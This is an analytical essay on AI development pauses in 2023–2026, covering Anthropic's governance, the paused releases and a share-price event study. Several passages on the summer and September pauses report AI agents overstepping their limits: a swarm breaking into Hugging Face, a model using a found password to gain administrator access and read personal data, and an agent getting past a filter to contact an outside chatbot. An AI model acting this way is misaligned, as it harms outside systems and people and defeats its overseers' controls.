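Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its approach to safety, so there is reason to expect more caution from them than from an average owner. But they also built a company that competes to develop the most advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes self-improving AI as central to the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. He concluded in October that the company would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay a month later showed that this conclusion was too strong,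 at least for a short pause. Still, a founder who believes that his company is safer than its rivals has a reason to keep it ahead of them.

Sharing control among seven people gives some protection against one person's bad judgement. Suppose each founder has a 20% chance of wrongly backing a dangerous plan. If one founder decides alone, the plan goes ahead 20% of the time. If the seven judge independently and four have to agree, it goes ahead about 3% of the time. But Anthropic's founders have worked together for years, some for more than a decade, so they probably share many blind spots. If they always agreed, the chance would be 20% again. The founders vote on directors and shareholder matters, while Amodei and his staff run the company day to day.

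Anthropic's trust could correct a mistake by all seven founders, because the directors it chooses don't owe the founders their seats. To do so, it would need to know about the danger in time, keep all four seats filled, and choose directors willing to face a staff revolt. It has not yet had a public test of this kind. OpenAI's board had the legal power to win such a fight in 2023 but lost, partly because the staff could continue their work at Microsoft. Anthropic's staff could also find jobs at a rival, so the trust would have a better chance if the rival had to pause too.

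## Announced AI pauses and the response of companies and markets, 2023 to 2026

A board that wants to halt an AI developer has a better chance if the developer's rivals have to stop too, and most calls to pause since 2023 have faced the problem that rivals might not stop. Developers ignored the best-known early call. By 2026 they were announcing their own pauses, but most lasted only weeks, and the companies decided when to stop and restart.

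### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt in AI training and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. According to Gizmodo, the tens of thousands of signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

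In 2023, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Many didn't believe that the pause would happen, or that it would achieve much if it did. A common reason for signing was worry about the pace of competition between companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

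The competition continued, with Anthropic releasing Claude 2 in July and Google releasing its first Gemini models in December. Musk, one of the few signatories with enough money to change the pace of AI development, funded another competitor, xAI. He had registered the company about two weeks before the letter came out and launched it publicly in July.

OpenAI is harder to classify. In April 2023 Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for a while it may have been doing roughly what the letter asked. But he also criticized the letter, and there is no sign that it slowed OpenAI down.

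In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument about the value of waiting is reasonable, although he ran a company that would have had to stop.

### Promises that depend on rivals

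Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has some logic, because a company that pauses without a lead may give up its position and prevent very little danger. But the condition will rarely hold for long, because leads among American developers usually last only a few months. A one-year pause would outlast almost any of them. Anthropic also has to judge how far ahead it is, and has a financial interest in the answer.

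Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of Anthropic, cites a post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June that year and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This delay was longer than the one in November. However, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, so keeping a model off the market doesn't guarantee that nobody outside the company will use it.

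The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in June that there should be a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Both positions allow each company to continue developing AI until others act.

Anthropic's proposal also gave little detail. The company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

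### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Six days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

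Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed a similar pause of several weeks in some training of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes further failures that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. Four models reached real computer systems because someone had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. One model, while working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system, and read someone's personal data.

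Pressure also came from inside the industry. Employees published a letter in July, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

OpenAI paused again that month, after an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. The company stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

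The companies lost time to these pauses, which no law required. But most of the pauses followed an incident that the company had to investigate anyway, so they are weaker evidence that a developer would slow down because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared. OpenAI's shelved release is the most convincing case, because the company gave up sales of a model it had already built. Outsiders can check that the model isn't on sale, but not whether OpenAI's staff are using it.

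OpenAI has also postponed its share listing until 2027, according to WSB Radio's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record*. This is a delay in raising money, not in developing AI. It may spare OpenAI's managers some pressure from public shareholders, but it keeps the company dependent on private investors for longer.

### The September essay

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably over the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by hijacking large numbers of computers.

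He used *pacing* to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that it was. He wasn't asking companies to stop training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China. Without government help, companies that agreed to limit their progress might also break competition law. Executives could therefore endorse the plan knowing that nobody could yet hold them to most of it.

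Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating, which is hard because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

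Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by watching from inside, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Mowshowitz thinks the commitment was excellent but says the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Payment could also give evaluators a reason not to upset the companies they evaluate. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

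Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release didn't break any promise, since Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, but it fits what Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, because new models bring in customers and revenue. It also warned that safety research competes with model development for money, computing power and skilled staff. In one sample week in July, safety received 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development.

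### The six-week delay

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 differed from the summer pauses because, he said, no incident or specific concern had prompted it. He wanted time to protect the new model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve its *alignment*, how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values.

He also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. After training any model that advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

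The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, which achieves little if nobody uses the time. Moving 100 people away from building models slows development and speeds up safety research for as long as they stay in their new roles.

The table sorts the main calls and pauses by outcome.

| Call or pause | Outcome | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Ignored | Development at all the leading laboratories |
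| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Conditional on a lead over rivals | Training and releases |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Conditional on rivals taking part | Training and releases |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses, summer 2026 | Adopted for weeks | Preparations for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Evaluators adopted in part; the rest conditional | Launch of Claude Opus 5.5 |
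| OpenAI's second pause and shelved release, September 2026 | Adopted until OpenAI trusts its safeguards | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Adopted for at least six weeks | Sale of existing models and other research |

No government had made any of these pauses binding by early December. There is also no clear public sign that an investor, lender or large customer asked for one. The companies' executives announced them and gave safety or security as the reason. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders couldn't have voted the delay down, so their silence is weak evidence of what they wanted.

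### Reading the share price

Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 at the close on Friday, November 27, to $106.45 at the close on Monday, November 30, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. This is the closest thing so far to a market test of an AI pause, though it is a poor test.

In an event study, researchers usually estimate a share's expected rise from how it has moved with the whole market over several months. If a share tends to move one and a half times as much as the market, and the market rises by 1%, the expected rise is 1.5%. If the share gains 15.9%, the remaining 14.4% is the *abnormal return*, which the news might explain. The researchers then check whether this is large compared with the share's usual unexplained movements.

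Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, which gives five daily changes in its closing price. With so few, an abnormal return is statistically significant only if it is more than three times the usual unexplained movement, instead of about twice. The price had also been volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on November 25, 24% below the first day's close. By Friday the shares had risen 24% from that low. They gained another 8.3% on December 3, the day Nasdaq said Anthropic would join its main index of large companies. If the usual unexplained movement was 6% a day, even a 15.9% rise would not be significant.

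The timing also casts doubt on whether the announcement caused the whole gain. The announcement came before trading began, so investors could act on it as soon as the market opened. The shares opened at $96.71, up 5.3%, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), and rose another 10% during the day. Investors may have needed hours to read and assess an essay of over 4,000 words, but the later gain could easily have had other causes.

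There were at least three possible explanations. Investors expected Anthropic to make an announcement about encryption, after a weekend of rumours that its AI had found ways to break it. Some speculated that the company's November revenue had beaten expectations. And funds that track share indexes compiled by MSCI had to buy Anthropic's shares around the close that day.

MSCI (2026) confirms that its November index changes took effect at the close on November 30. Its announcement doesn't name Anthropic among the main additions, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI gave the company early entry on the same date. The funds' purchases probably helped the price, though by an unknown amount. Investors had known about the purchases for more than a week and could have bought earlier. Joining an index also doesn't always raise a share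 price. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

Gains in other companies' shares support the encryption explanation. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that Cloudflare rose by 11.8% that Monday, Palo Alto Networks by 10.1%, CrowdStrike by 8.3% and Okta by 4.2%. All four sell cybersecurity products, and their average gain was 8.6%. If the same news lifted Anthropic by the same amount, only about 7 percentage points of its rise would be left to explain. But Amodei's warnings about AI might have raised demand for cybersecurity, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay either.

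The delay wasn't entirely new to investors. Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus it filed publicly on October 26. According to Tech Trenches and a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. It also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The new details in the essay were a minimum of six weeks, a start in January, a possible extension, and alignment as a further reason. Investors who had read the prospectus had had five weeks to take most of this into account.

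Even a study free of confounding events might not detect the cost of the delay. Suppose the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks. At a discount rate of 10%, that would lower the company's value by 1.1%, or about $14 billion. Anthropic's shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival, but investors don't seem to have expected many to leave.

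The other pauses can't be compared directly because OpenAI isn't listed, and neither was Anthropic when it paused training in the summer. The closest substitute is Anthropic's share sale. The delay had been public for more than three weeks when Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17% on the first day. Investors might have paid even more without the delay, but the sale and the later rise are still weak evidence that they don't severely punish a developer for a short pause.

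### The sceptics and the companies' reply

Tech Trenches makes the strongest case against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because investors could sue over a false statement in the prospectus. The listing therefore made the delay a little easier to believe.

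Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in money, with new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before the listing. The delayed model wouldn't have been on sale for some time anyway, so the delay had little effect on revenue in the quarter when the company sold its shares. The hold on new releases may cost the company more, depending on how long it lasts.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear near a product launch or a financing event. The September essay came ten days before the launch of Opus 5.5, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. But about three quarters of the days from September to November fell within eleven days of the Opus launch, the public prospectus, the November releases or the listing, so the timing alone is poor evidence of a marketing plan.

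Others worry more about the law Amodei wants. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, repeats the charge that regulation would help the largest developers shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says much about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests the opposite motive, that the September plan was an attempt to get ahead of stricter government rules. Both could be partly right, since a large developer might like rules that burden small rivals but dislike ones that burden itself.

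Amodei replies that six weeks is a real sacrifice in such a close race. He agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and gives this as a reason for Congress to act. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Someone trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to make these requests. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in October would have overridden several kinds of state rule. After critics objected, the company said it would revise that part.

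He also believes that one company's caution spreads to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, skilled staff can push developers towards caution, as well as towards a quick return to work, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days. It didn't announce a matching delay on November 30, but Altman and Brockman published a statement that day saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement set no threshold or timetable.

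Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined.

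### Six weeks at twice the speed

METR's researchers studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29 and published their findings on November 5. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

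The estimate has limits. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that METR considered the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Many real jobs are less clearly specified than the tasks in question. The blog's author also found some of the year's new Claude models worse than the old ones for his own programming.

If the estimate is right, the delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the earlier speed, 77% more than in the previous year. The pause would have to last 26 weeks to bring the year's progress back down to the previous year's level.

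| Speed compared with a year earlier | Yearly progress despite a six-week halt | Pause needed to return to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 15% more | 12 weeks |
| 2 times | 77% more | 26 weeks |
| 3 times | 165% more | about 35 weeks |

The real reduction in progress is probably smaller than in this calculation, because a delay to pretraining doesn't stop work on existing models.

The 14-day waiting period addresses the cause of the acceleration more directly. Anthropic released major models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. At that rate, if each new model advanced the frontier, the rule would keep the newest one out of research on more capable models about 30% of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, and safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would be longer than the gap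 between models, so developers would always have to build with an older one. For now, Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and nobody outside the company is known to check.

Its rivals haven't stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of AI coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

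How much Anthropic's delay slows the whole field depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If it would have built a dangerous system three months before anyone else, a six-week delay means the system arrives six weeks later. If its lead is only one month, a rival builds the system first, one month after Anthropic would have. If Anthropic is already behind, the delay doesn't change when the system arrives.
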